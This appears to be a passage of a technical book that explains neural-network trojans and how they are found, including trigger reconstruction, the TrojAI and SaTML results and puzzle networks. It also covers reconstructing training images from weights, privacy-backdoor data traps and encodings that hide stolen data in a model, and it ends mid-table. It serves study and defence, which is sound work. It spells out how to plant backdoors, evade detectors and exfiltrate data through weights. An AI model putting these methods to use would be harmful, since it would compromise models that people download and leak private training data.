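The images were 28×28-pixel handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Casper's rule labelled about half of them 0 and the rest 1, regardless of which digit they showed. Solvers had the trained network and the images but not the labels. They also had four hints: there were only two labels, the network was right on 95.58% of test images, the rule could be stated in one sentence, and a certain picture of a handwritten 1 "may be helpful".

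The network's second-to-last layer had 200 neurons, and its output layer had one unit for each label. The label depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn subtracted one unit's weights from the other's. The result was one number per neuron for how strongly it pushes the network towards label 1. All the neurons that mattered pushed in that direction, which suggested that label 0 was the default.

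They then recorded the 200 activations for each MNIST image and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation, so they could plot each image as a point on a flat chart. The points formed a V:

```
label 1                         label 1
     \                           /
       \                       /
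         \                   /
           \               /
             \           /
                label 0
```

The V suggested that the network had two separate criteria for label 1. To identify them, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn synthesised images that excited each arm of the V, but the results were unclear. Images for the 200 individual neurons were more useful. Some looked like a 1 and others like its photographic negative. The neurons that responded to a 1 placed images on the right arm, and those that responded to the negative placed them on the left.

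They gave the network the clue image, which fell further out on the right arm than any other image. The most extreme image on the left arm was a handwritten 0, which was not useful. They then tried the negative of the clue, and it matched the left arm's direction.

The remaining task was to turn this into a formula. They tried several and judged each by how cleanly it separated the two labels and how closely it followed an image's position along the first PCA direction. The best was

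s = Σ image × (clue − 0.5)

where the sum runs over all pixels. The network gives label 0 when −17305 < s < −7762 and label 1 otherwise. Their published summary misprints this by giving label 0 in both cases, but clear matches to either the 1 or its negative get label 1. About 17,000 images score above this range, 14,000 below it and 29,000 within it.

The thresholds fit images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a clue scaled from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from the clue makes s equal to half the ink on the clue's strokes minus half the ink elsewhere. A large 0 scores very low because most of its ink lies around the clue's 1 rather than on it, which may be why a large 0 appeared at the end of the left arm.

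The formula agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels. Casper later revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that his rule used the L1 distance between an image and the clue, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance got label 1, and those at a medium distance got label 0. If every pixel of the clue were pure black or pure white, the distance would be

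L1 = 255N − 2s

where N is the number of white pixels in the clue. A medium distance would then correspond exactly to a medium s. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had therefore found almost the same rule in a different form. Grey pixels at the edges of the strokes account for some of the difference, and the network itself broke the rule on more than 4% of test images.

### Testing the explanation

A formula can predict a network's labels without describing how the network produces them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 of the 200 neurons detected the 1, 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing useful. They tested this by ablation, disabling part of the network to see what changed.

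Their first attempt, setting neurons to zero, gave misleading results. The detectors for the negative slightly lower the score for label 1 even when they haven't detected anything. Setting them to zero removed this effect and pushed almost every image to label 1, so they set each neuron to its lowest value on any image in the dataset.

Among images closer to the negative, disabling the 31 detectors for the negative left only about 50% of labels unchanged, which is no better than chance, while disabling the 48 detectors for the 1 had almost no effect. Among images closer to the 1, the results were reversed. If the explanation is right, an image should get label 0 when its detectors are disabled. A result near 50% fits this if about half the images in each group already had label 0.

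They also used causal scrubbing, a stricter test. An explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a neuron does nothing, its activation on one image can be replaced with its activation on any other. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the explanation allows and checks whether the network's outputs stay the same. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn followed these rules:

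- A useless neuron takes its value from a random image.
- If an image doesn't resemble the 1, a detector for the 1 takes its value from another image that doesn't resemble it either.
- If an image does resemble the 1, the detector takes its value from an image with a similar score s.
- The same applies to detectors for the negative.

With all these replacements made at once, the network kept 93% to 94% of its labels as long as the matched scores differed by no more than 1%, so the explanation didn't account for about 6% of its behaviour.

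The clue made the task easier. Casper regrets including it, because one person found the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside it. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the task without it. Still, the visualisations showed only that the network detected a 1 and its negative, and the exact 1 in the formula came from the clue. Pearce and colleagues' bilinear method needed no clue, but it did not work on the architecture Casper used.

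A second challenge suggests that some rules can't be recovered from a network. Casper trained a small transformer to label pairs of whole numbers, using a rule that combined several inequalities with a remainder after division by 8. The network was about 97% accurate on pairs it had not seen. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it produced its answers but argued that finding the original rule from it would not be feasible. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs, so it may never have contained the rule in any compact form. Casper had asked for the rule, but he accepted their explanation as a solution.

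### Searching for a trigger

The PCA plot worked because ordinary digits activated both sets of detectors. A trojan stays inactive on ordinary images, so an investigator who doesn't have the trigger must synthesise it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of searching for a small patch that makes a network give the same label to almost any image.

They describe a patch by a picture Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Applying the patch to an image x gives

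x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the patch replaces it. For a suspected target label t, the search adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The loss is low when the network f gives the patched image the label t. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class. The same patch has to work on a set of clean images, and Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch succeeds on more than 99% of them.

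Some patch exists for every label, even in a clean network. A trojan's target label should need an unusually small one, because the network has learned a shortcut to it. The method therefore repeats the search for every label and looks for an outlier among the sizes. Suppose a network has seven labels and the search finds patches of these sizes:

15, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110, 130

The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Wang and colleagues score each label by dividing its distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance, and they flag a small patch if the score exceeds 2. The first label scores 85 / 14.826 = 5.7, so it would count as a likely target. The last label scores 2.02, but its patch is unusually large, so they don't flag it.

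The method was tested on six networks with trojans. Four had learned to respond to a white square in the bottom right corner, and the other two came from an earlier attack whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. All six scored above 3, while clean versions of the same networks scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in one face-recognition network and one in another.

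| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces, square designed to excite neurons | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces, watermark designed to excite neurons | 3,598 | 574.24 |

The sizes are the sums of the mask values. In the first four networks, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the white square and roughly resembled it, though some had missing or coloured pixels. In the last two, it appeared in a different place and looked nothing like the planted trigger. All the recovered patches still worked on more than 97.5% of images. They also activated the same neurons as the original triggers, though usually less strongly.

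The search can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the trigger its maker planted. The 2026 paper *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* explains this geometrically, treating a trigger as something that moves an image's activations into a region that the later layers classify as the target class. Any other change that moves them there also works. Finding one such trigger is enough to prove that a network is unsafe, but an investigator who wants to know which sticker an attacker plans to use needs the original.

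Attackers can also make the search harder. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes two attacks, GRASP and BELT, that leave the planted trigger effective but make nearby variations less likely to work. Gradient descent relies on these near misses for guidance, much as the search in Flagsifier succeeded because partly correct strings raised the score.

A wrong assumption about the trigger's shape can lead a defence to identify the wrong target label. *GARD* (2026) examined InverTune, a defence that uses a local patch to identify the target before it reconstructs the trigger. On a CLIP model with a backdoor for "banana", InverTune correctly identified "banana" when the trigger was a small patch. When the experimenters replaced the patch with a pattern spread over the whole image, InverTune identified "screen" as the target, although the new trigger worked 93.77% of the time.

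### Results from larger tests

The US intelligence research agency IARPA compared many such methods in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. They divide the methods into three families. The first adjusts input images, as Neural Cleanse does. The second looks for neurons that switch the output to the target class, then synthesises an input that activates them. The third searches for a pattern in an inner layer's activations, which helps with triggers that have no fixed appearance, such as a photographic filter.

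The main alternative is to look for statistical signs of a trojan in the weights. One sign that is easy to calculate comes from the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. The row for a trojan's target class often has an unusually large sum, because the network must assign almost any image to that class when the trigger is present. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly by their weights, then confirming suspicious cases by reconstructing a trigger. Weight analysis alone gives only a probability that a trojan exists.

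Detectors of trojaned models vary widely in success. The TrojAI report measures them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. A simple linear method scored 0.99 in one round of image classifiers but 0.52, close to guessing, in a round of object-detection models. The best other method in that second round scored 0.93.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) compared a weight-based detector called MIST with Neural Cleanse and two other methods on 32 combinations of dataset and attack. MIST was the most accurate on 24, tied for first on seven and trailed by five percentage points on the last one. But unlike the other methods, it needs a clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

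Even a small, effective trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with a network. Reese and colleagues found that clean networks can develop "natural trojans" from misleading patterns in their training data, such as the grass in photographs of cows. Someone could exploit these much like a planted trigger, so an auditor should still report them, but would need other evidence to call them sabotage.

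### Whether people can recognise the triggers

A reconstructed patch can fool the network and still be meaningless to a person. Casper, Li and colleagues therefore tested how well such images help people identify a trigger in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by altering or relabelling a small share of the images, about one in 3,000 for most trojans, and training the network further. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

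| Type of trojan | Example | How often the triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | An elephant-skin texture over the whole image makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the scene makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Casper and colleagues tried nine methods of synthesising or searching for trigger images. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. A method derived from Neural Cleanse and the 2017 style of feature visualisation with Fourier parameterisation did worst. Visualising the output unit of the target class worked better than visualising ten inner neurons that strongly affected it. Casper and colleagues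 think that the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that images for single neurons mostly add distractions.

They also tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Most were barely better than a simple edge detector at locating the trigger, even though they were given images that already contained it.

This benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to produce ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans and beat the 49% record. In a separate challenge, they had to identify four secret natural-feature triggers by any means, knowing only the network and the target classes. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four main entries:

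- **RFLA-Gen2**, by Yun and colleagues, trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the target label without resembling the target. It also compares the mistakes of the trojaned network with those of a clean one.
- **FEUD**, by Moore and colleagues, finds a rough patch by gradient descent, uses CLIP to describe it in words and has a diffusion model redraw it as a clearer picture.
- **TextCAVs**, by Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to translate a word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much a move in that direction raises the target class. Words that affect the trojaned network more than a clean one are suspects.
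- **Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimises pixels with few assumptions about how natural images look, and rewards variety among the results.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results:

| Entry | Place in the main challenge | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4 | 3 of 4 |

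The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which probably helped them separate the trigger from the ordinary features of the target class. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, who entered only the second challenge, guessed that boxing gloves made the network answer "punching bag". That was plausible, but the trigger was the potted plant. Tagade and Rumbelow had similar trouble when they simply maximised the output for a class, because its ordinary features tended to hide the trojan. Someone who downloads a single unfamiliar model may have no clean version to compare it with.

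Methods from the benchmark and the competition together succeeded on all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but none reliably revealed the style trojans. A texture that affects the whole image is hard to show in a patch, and people may not recognise it even when a method reproduces it. The tests were also easier than a real search in some ways, because entrants knew which classes to investigate and the people judging the images chose from eight options that included the right answer.

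### Triggers and answers that are not pictures

Some puzzle networks contain secrets that would mean little even if they were visualised perfectly. GovTech Singapore announced a security competition in *Singapore AI CTF (11 Oct 2025)* (2025), and one of its puzzles was a digit classifier with 11 classes. Ten were for the digits, and contestants had to find an image that activated the eleventh.

*AICTF 2025 Qualifiers* (2025) solved it with arithmetic. A file supplied with the puzzle contained three 8×8 matrices, A₁ to A₃, and three target numbers, y₁ to y₃. The solver had to find a list σ of eight bits such that

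m Aᵢ σ ≡ yᵢ (mod 256)

for all three matrices. Here m is a row of eight ones, and "mod 256" means that only the remainder after division by 256 has to match. There are just 2⁸ = 256 possible values of σ, so a short program could try them all. If the matrices are random, a wrong value has about a 1 in 17 million chance of satisfying all three equations. The program found 10010000. Joining m and σ gives 16 bits:

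```
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
```

The trigger was these bits, written as bright and dark pixels at the start of the image's top row. A second write-up, *MNIST*, uses an otherwise black image with ten white pixels. Someone who saw this image in a visualisation could easily mistake it for noise at the edge. The solvers found it because the condition was in a file they could read and had few possible solutions. The provably undetectable backdoors discussed later use cryptography to rule out such shortcuts.

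Jane Street's puzzle network hid a computation. It took text as input and returned 0 for almost everything, including the sample input "vegetable dog". According to Jane Street, a university student named Alex solved it. He began by plotting the weights of the last layers, which were all whole numbers, so someone had evidently designed the network by hand instead of training it.

The plots also showed three copies of the same pattern in the second-to-last layer, with biases that differed by one from copy to copy. Alex worked out that these layers checked whether a 16-byte value produced by the rest of the network matched a stored one. For each byte v and its stored value x, they calculate

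ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, the result is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise:

```
v - x                 -2   -1    0    1    2

ReLU(v - x - 1)        0    0    0    0    1
-2 ReLU(v - x)         0    0    0   -2   -4
ReLU(v - x + 1)        0    0    1    2    3

sum                    0    0    1    0    0
```

The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if every byte matches. Feature visualisation fails here because a small change to a byte that is off by more than one leaves the sum at 0, so the gradient doesn't show which way to change the byte.

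Alex tried to solve the whole network as a system of equations. He merged neurons that only copied values, which reduced the network from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. That left 20,000 variables, which was still too many.

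A plot of the layers' widths showed a pattern that repeated 32 times, and he learned that many common hash functions work in 32 blocks. A hash function turns any text into a short code that is hard to reverse. He fed text into the network and compared the values near the end with the output of several hash functions. They matched MD5, so the value stored in the biases was the MD5 hash of the secret text.

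Next, Alex spent two days investigating why the network gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters, in case this offered a way to reverse the calculation. The cause was an accidental bug. The intended solution was to guess the text, and hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. His first list of 10,000 common words gave 100 million pairs, none of which had the right hash, but a larger list contained the answer.

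## Training images that remain in the weights

Training images can end up in a network's weights unintentionally because of the way a unit learns. This differs from the hash in Jane Street's network, which someone put there on purpose.

### How a unit adds up its training images

Suppose a first-layer unit computes

h = ReLU(w · x + b)

where x is an image written as a list of pixel values. Training changes w according to the gradient of the loss L. While the unit is active, raising a weight slightly raises h in proportion to the pixel that the weight multiplies, so

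∇w L = (∂L/∂h) x  and  ∇b L = ∂L/∂h

An inactive unit has a gradient of zero. Since ∂L/∂h is a single number, every update adds a multiple of the whole image to the weights. After plain gradient descent,

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where w₀ holds the starting weights and cᵢ adds up all the updates from image i. If only one image ever activated the unit, subtracting w₀ would leave a scaled copy of that image, much as in Neurovision.

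With several images, the copies overlap. Here a unit has trained on three 3×3 images, with coefficients 2, −1 and 1:

```
image A     image B     image C     2A - B + C

0 1 0       0 0 0       1 0 0        1  2  0
0 1 0       1 1 1       0 1 0       -1  2 -1
0 1 0       0 0 0       0 0 1        0  2  1
```

The vertical bar is still visible because A has the largest coefficient, but B and C are hard to make out. They can't be calculated from the sum either, because it gives only nine equations for 30 unknowns (27 pixel values and three coefficients), and infinitely many other sets of images fit equally well. When thousands of photographs contribute, only their common features stand out, which is why the template for "horse" has two heads.

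A convolutional filter blends even a single image, because it applies the same weights at every position. Its gradient is

∇w L = Σ (∂L/∂yₚ) xₚ

where xₚ is the patch under the filter at position p and yₚ is the weighted sum there. Take the 5×5 stripe from the first worked example of a convolution. A 3×3 filter covers nine patches of it, and if all nine have the same derivative, they add up to

```
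6 9 6
6 9 6
6 9 6
```

This is a soft vertical band that no longer shows where the stripe's edges were. With padding, the filter adds up 1,024 patches from each 32×32 photograph in the training set.

### Reconstructing images from the finished weights

The images mixed into one template can't be separated using that template alone, but a layer has many templates, which mix the same images in different proportions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) showed that the weights of a whole network can provide enough equations to recover some of the images.

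They studied networks that sort images into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of a single output Φ(θ; x). Here θ stands for all the parameters. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions settle. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe those proportions. They approach a point that meets the standard conditions for a solution to this problem:

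minimise ½‖θ‖²  subject to  yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image

One of these conditions, called stationarity, is

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Each λᵢ is zero or positive, and it can be positive only for images on the margin, meaning those for which yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1. These are the images closest to the boundary between the classes.

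For a first-layer unit, the stationarity condition again makes the weights a weighted sum of images. But the starting weights no longer appear in the equation, and all the gradients are those of the trained network, which the investigator has. Only the images and their multipliers λᵢ are unknown.

The theorems hold when training steps are extremely small and the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every parameter by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer.

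To find the images, Haim and colleagues start with random noise and use gradient descent to minimise

‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + penalties

over candidate images xᵢ and multipliers λᵢ. The penalties discourage negative multipliers and pixel values outside the range −1 to 1. Half the candidates get the label 1 and half −1. The investigator doesn't need to know the size of the training set, only an upper limit, because spare candidates can have a multiplier of zero.

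They tested this on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. One had learned to tell vehicles from animals in 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to tell odd from even digits in 500 MNIST images. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.07 million parameters, each of which gives one equation. A search with 1,000 candidate images has about 3.07 million unknowns, so there are more equations than unknowns.

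The search recovered dozens of training images from each network, slightly noisy but easy to match with the originals. At most three or four of the 1,000 first-layer templates resembled a training image when plotted. Activation maximisation, which here meant maximising or minimising the network's output, gave only blurred, generic images of each class.

Haim and colleagues worked under favourable conditions, training the networks for a million passes through the data with first-layer weights that started close to zero. They ran each search 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates, and identified the successes by comparing candidates with the real training images. This shows that the images were in the weights, but someone without the training set would have had to find a few dozen good images among the 100,000.

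### More classes, weight decay and pretrained networks

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several classes by replacing the single output in the stationarity condition with the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity (SSIM) to a training image was at least 0.4, where 1 means identical. Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, they recovered 101 from a network with ten classes and 40 from one with two. More images lie on a margin when there are more classes, because there are more boundaries between them.

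They also found a simpler route to the same kind of equation. Many developers train with weight decay, which adds ½μ‖θ‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. When training has converged, the gradient of the total is zero, so

θ = −(1/μ) Σ (∂Lᵢ/∂Φ) ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on image i. The weights are again a sum of one gradient per training image. This derivation doesn't depend on the kind of loss or need tiny starting weights, and for some values of μ the networks gave up more images than they did without weight decay.

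Images were harder to recover from larger training sets. With ten images, hidden layers of 100 units were enough to recover all of them. With 500 images and two classes, even layers of 1,000 units allowed recovery of at most 8% of the images. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered some images from a training set of 5,000, at lower quality, by using layers of 10,000 units.

These scores depend partly on the training images themselves. Before scoring, the candidate nearest to each training image was averaged with any others that were almost as near, which an investigator without the training images couldn't do.

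Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, applied the method to a more common situation. A developer with few images often passes them through a large pretrained network and trains a small classifier on the resulting embeddings, here lists of 768 numbers, so the classifier's first layer adds up embeddings instead of pixels. Oz and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100 images each, for example to separate animals from plants. Most were more than 95% accurate on new images, so they were useful, unlike the ten-class network above, which was 32% accurate.

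One study recovered embeddings from a classifier's weights and turned them into pictures by feature inversion. Many of the pictures clearly resembled particular training images. Their quality depended on the pretrained network, and DINO and ViT gave the best results. The usual inversion failed for CLIP, so the study used an image generator instead. The generator always produces a natural-looking picture, but sometimes the picture matched the training image only in the kind of object it showed.

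Inverting one embedding took about half an hour on a graphics processor, and the searches produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidates. In their main results, Oz and colleagues used the real embeddings to choose the 40 best candidates. They also developed a way to choose without the real embeddings, which removes one of the biggest obstacles to using the method on a stranger's model. It groups similar candidates into clusters and inverts a representative of each.

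### Convolutional and symmetric networks

The theorems also cover convolutional networks, but Haim and colleagues could not get the search to work on them. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered training images from a small convolutional network trained with weight decay. It had 32 filters of 3×3 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units and a single output.

Nearly all the network's weights, roughly 30 million, are in the fully connected layer. The filters have only 864 weights in total, and one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the filters can't have stored the images. As derived earlier, each image adds a multiple of its feature maps to the fully connected layer's weights. Networks that shrink their feature maps heavily before a small final layer can store much less image information this way.

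Symmetry causes another problem. Some networks give the same output for an image and its mirror image, so both satisfy the stationarity condition equally well. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, found that the search often drifts towards the average of the two, in which the picture and its reflection overlap. If quarter turns also leave the output unchanged, the average covers eight versions of the image.

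This happens partly because gradient descent can't break a symmetry. If the left and right halves of a candidate image mirror each other, the halves of its gradient do too, so every later step preserves the symmetry. Elbaz and colleagues don't fully understand why the search moves toward symmetrical images in the first place.

One remedy was to generate the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking images. For 50 MNIST digits and a network that ignores reflection, this lowered the average dissimilarity between the reconstructions and the originals from 0.464 to 0.285. A second, which pushes the search away from symmetrical images, made little difference on CIFAR-10. Elbaz and colleagues tested only reflections and rotations, but many ordinary convolutional networks give nearly the same output when an object moves slightly, so images reconstructed from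 them may blur in a similar way.

### Different images that give the same weights

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equations for recovering training data from a two-layer ReLU network can have infinitely many solutions, even when there are more equations than unknowns.

The argument starts from the weighted sums. A two-pixel image, (0.6, 0.4), with a multiplier of 2 contributes (1.2, 0.8). Two images, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), each with a multiplier of 1, together contribute the same amount. If these two images activate the same units as the first and belong to the same class, they can replace it and every part of the stationarity condition still holds, because an active ReLU's output is linear in the image. Conversely, a weighted average can replace two training images that have the same label and the same active units.

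The training set determines how far the false images can be from the real ones. If some direction in pixel space is perpendicular to every training image, moving an image in that direction doesn't change any unit's response, so that distance can be arbitrarily large. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are almost always black, so they contribute nothing to the weights, and two false images can have opposite values there that cancel. Any set of 500 CIFAR-10 images has such directions, because 500 images can span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions.

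This shows that stationarity alone can't explain how Haim and colleagues recovered real images. They described their method as free of assumptions about the data, but in the image experiments they penalised pixel values outside the permitted range, which rules out the most distant false solutions. In a smaller test without this penalty, they recovered all 20 training points, but those points lay on a circle in two dimensions, so they spanned the whole input space.

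To test the role of this prior knowledge, Refael and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel, then searched without the penalty. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague traces of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, they failed completely. In another test, which used random points on a sphere instead of images, searches that started further from the real data also ended further from it, although their final losses were almost identical, between 330 and 332.

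They suggest a secret shift as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might work it out from the model.

The two groups also differ on the effect of long training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved reconstructions. Refael and colleagues argue that a network closer to exact stationarity is harder to attack, because an image can then split into two that lie further apart. Their theorem shows that such solutions exist but not that a search will reach one.

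Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, prove that the answer can be unique in a different kind of network. They replace ReLU with a power, tᵅ, in a two-layer network. The stationarity condition then determines:

| Power α | What the weights determine about the images on the margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the sum Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ |
| 2 | Only the sum Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which contains products of pairs of pixels |
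| 3 or more | Every image, under conditions on the images and the number of units |

Splitting an image in two can't be detected when α is 1, but it can at higher powers. Suppose a pixel with value 2 and multiplier 1 is split into two pixels with values 3 and 1, each with multiplier 1/2. The weighted sum of the values is still 2, but the weighted sum of their squares rises from 4 to 5, and the weighted sum of their cubes rises from 8 to 14.

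Different sets of images can still have the same totals for squares and products of pairs of pixels. With equal multipliers and labels, the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same totals as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Cubes distinguish the two sets, since the cubes of the first pixel add up to 1 for the first set and 0.728 for the second.

The conditions are demanding. The images must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and, treated as vectors, they must all have the same length. For images of d values, a cubic network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 units, which is 307,720 for MNIST and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. Each unit's weights are a sum of training images, so the condition on the units can hold only if the images span all of pixel space. Refael and colleagues' theorem about unlimited distances covers the case where they do not.

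The proofs are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about what explains the experiments. Shen and colleagues say their result explains earlier successes, but those successes came from ReLU networks with far fewer units. One of their own experiments fits the sceptical view better. When they ran the method of Haim and colleagues on 500 images, the loss fell steadily while the match with the real images first improved and then got worse, so a low loss did not prove that the candidates were genuine.

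Much of this ambiguity disappears if the investigator already has the images and only wants to know which ones the network trained on. Only the multipliers are then unknown, so the equations become linear. If the gradients are linearly independent, at most one set of multipliers fits exactly. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to ResNet-18, a much deeper convolutional network than the one that yielded reconstructions. The network had trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the test mixed these with 55,000 others. At a threshold strict enough to give no false positives, the method identified 1.41% of the training images, or about 350. The next-best method found 0.17%, but it can do better if the investigator knows how the developer trained the network.

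Golbari and colleagues note that reconstruction itself still works only for simple models and training sets of up to a few thousand images.

### Traps that store one image each

All these methods try to undo the mixing, but someone who controls the network's starting weights can prevent it. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes a pretrained model with altered weights. A victim downloads the model, trains it further on private images and shares the result. Unlike an attack that uses malicious training code, this one doesn't change the victim's software, and ordinary training writes the private images into the weights.

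The altered model contains units called data traps. The attacker sets each trap's bias so low that very few images activate it. When an image x̂ does, one training step changes the trap's weights and bias to

w′ = w − ηg x̂  and  b′ = b − ηg

where η is the step size and g = ∂L/∂h. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives x̂ exactly. For a two-pixel image (1, 0.5) and ηg = 2:

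```
                 weights       bias

before            1    1       -1.4
after            -1    0       -3.4
change           -2   -1       -2

change in weights / change in bias  =  1   0.5
```

The trap must then stay shut, or later images would mix with the first. For any new image x, its value before ReLU is now

(w · x + b) − ηg (x̂ · x + 1)

If pixels range from 0 to 1, the last bracket is always positive, so a large positive g keeps the trap off for every image. In the example, the value cannot exceed −3.4.

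The attacker makes g large and positive by connecting the trap to the outputs through a very large weight. When the trap fires, its signal outweighs the rest of the network and pushes the prediction towards an essentially arbitrary class. With C classes, that class is wrong with a probability of about 1 − 1/C, and the training step then sharply reduces the trap's activity. If the class is right, the step can make the trap fire on many later images, which makes the captured image unrecoverable.

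The attacker also has to choose how rarely a trap should fire. Each trap needs at least one image in the training set that activates it, but preferably no more than one in any batch (the group of images that a training step averages over), which leaves a wide range. Feng and Tramèr used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64 and set each trap's threshold so that about ten images activated it at the start. They chose the thresholds using the training images, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate them from similar data.

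Their network was fully connected, with 256 units per hidden layer, and 64 of the units were traps. With ten classes, perfectly set traps should capture 64 × 0.9 ≈ 58 images. After 20 passes through the data, most of the reconstructed images were indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps failed because they stayed open, and others held a blend of two images from the same batch. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, fewer traps stayed open, as the formula predicts.

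The change is large and negative, so a plot of a successful trap's final weights should look like a photographic negative of the captured image, even to someone who doesn't have the original model. In a convolutional network, a trap would fit best in a fully connected layer, where it would store feature maps instead of pixels. A shared convolutional filter would add up patches from every position that activated it.

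Feng and Tramèr also built traps into a vision transformer, which divides an image into 49 patches. A group of traps has to activate together to capture all the patches of one image. After the model had trained on Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs, Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable greyscale versions of whole images. The traps lowered the model's accuracy on new photographs from 91.3% to 82.6%, though an attacker could hide some of that loss by starting with a larger model.

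## Data written into the weights on purpose

A data trap captures whichever image happens to activate it. Someone who writes the training code has more control, because they can give the code access to the whole training set and choose what the finished model will store. Song and colleagues assume that, before releasing the model, the customer checks only its accuracy on new data and the gap between that and its accuracy on the training data. Under that assumption, the customer will not detect a payload that disturbs neither measure and will release it with the model.

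"Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much" describes four encodings. The first overwrites the least significant bits of the finished weights. The second trains the weights to correlate with the pixel values of secret pictures, and the third uses the sign of each weight to store one bit. The fourth leaves the training procedure unchanged and puts the data in the labels of made-up training images.

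The table gives the results for their CIFAR-10 network, which has about 460,000 parameters. Without a payload, the network classified 92.89% of new photographs correctly. The stolen pictures are greyscale versions of training images, with 1,024 pixels each. The pixel error is the average difference between the original and recovered brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Encoding | Payload | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Pixel error | Would a plot of the weights show it? |
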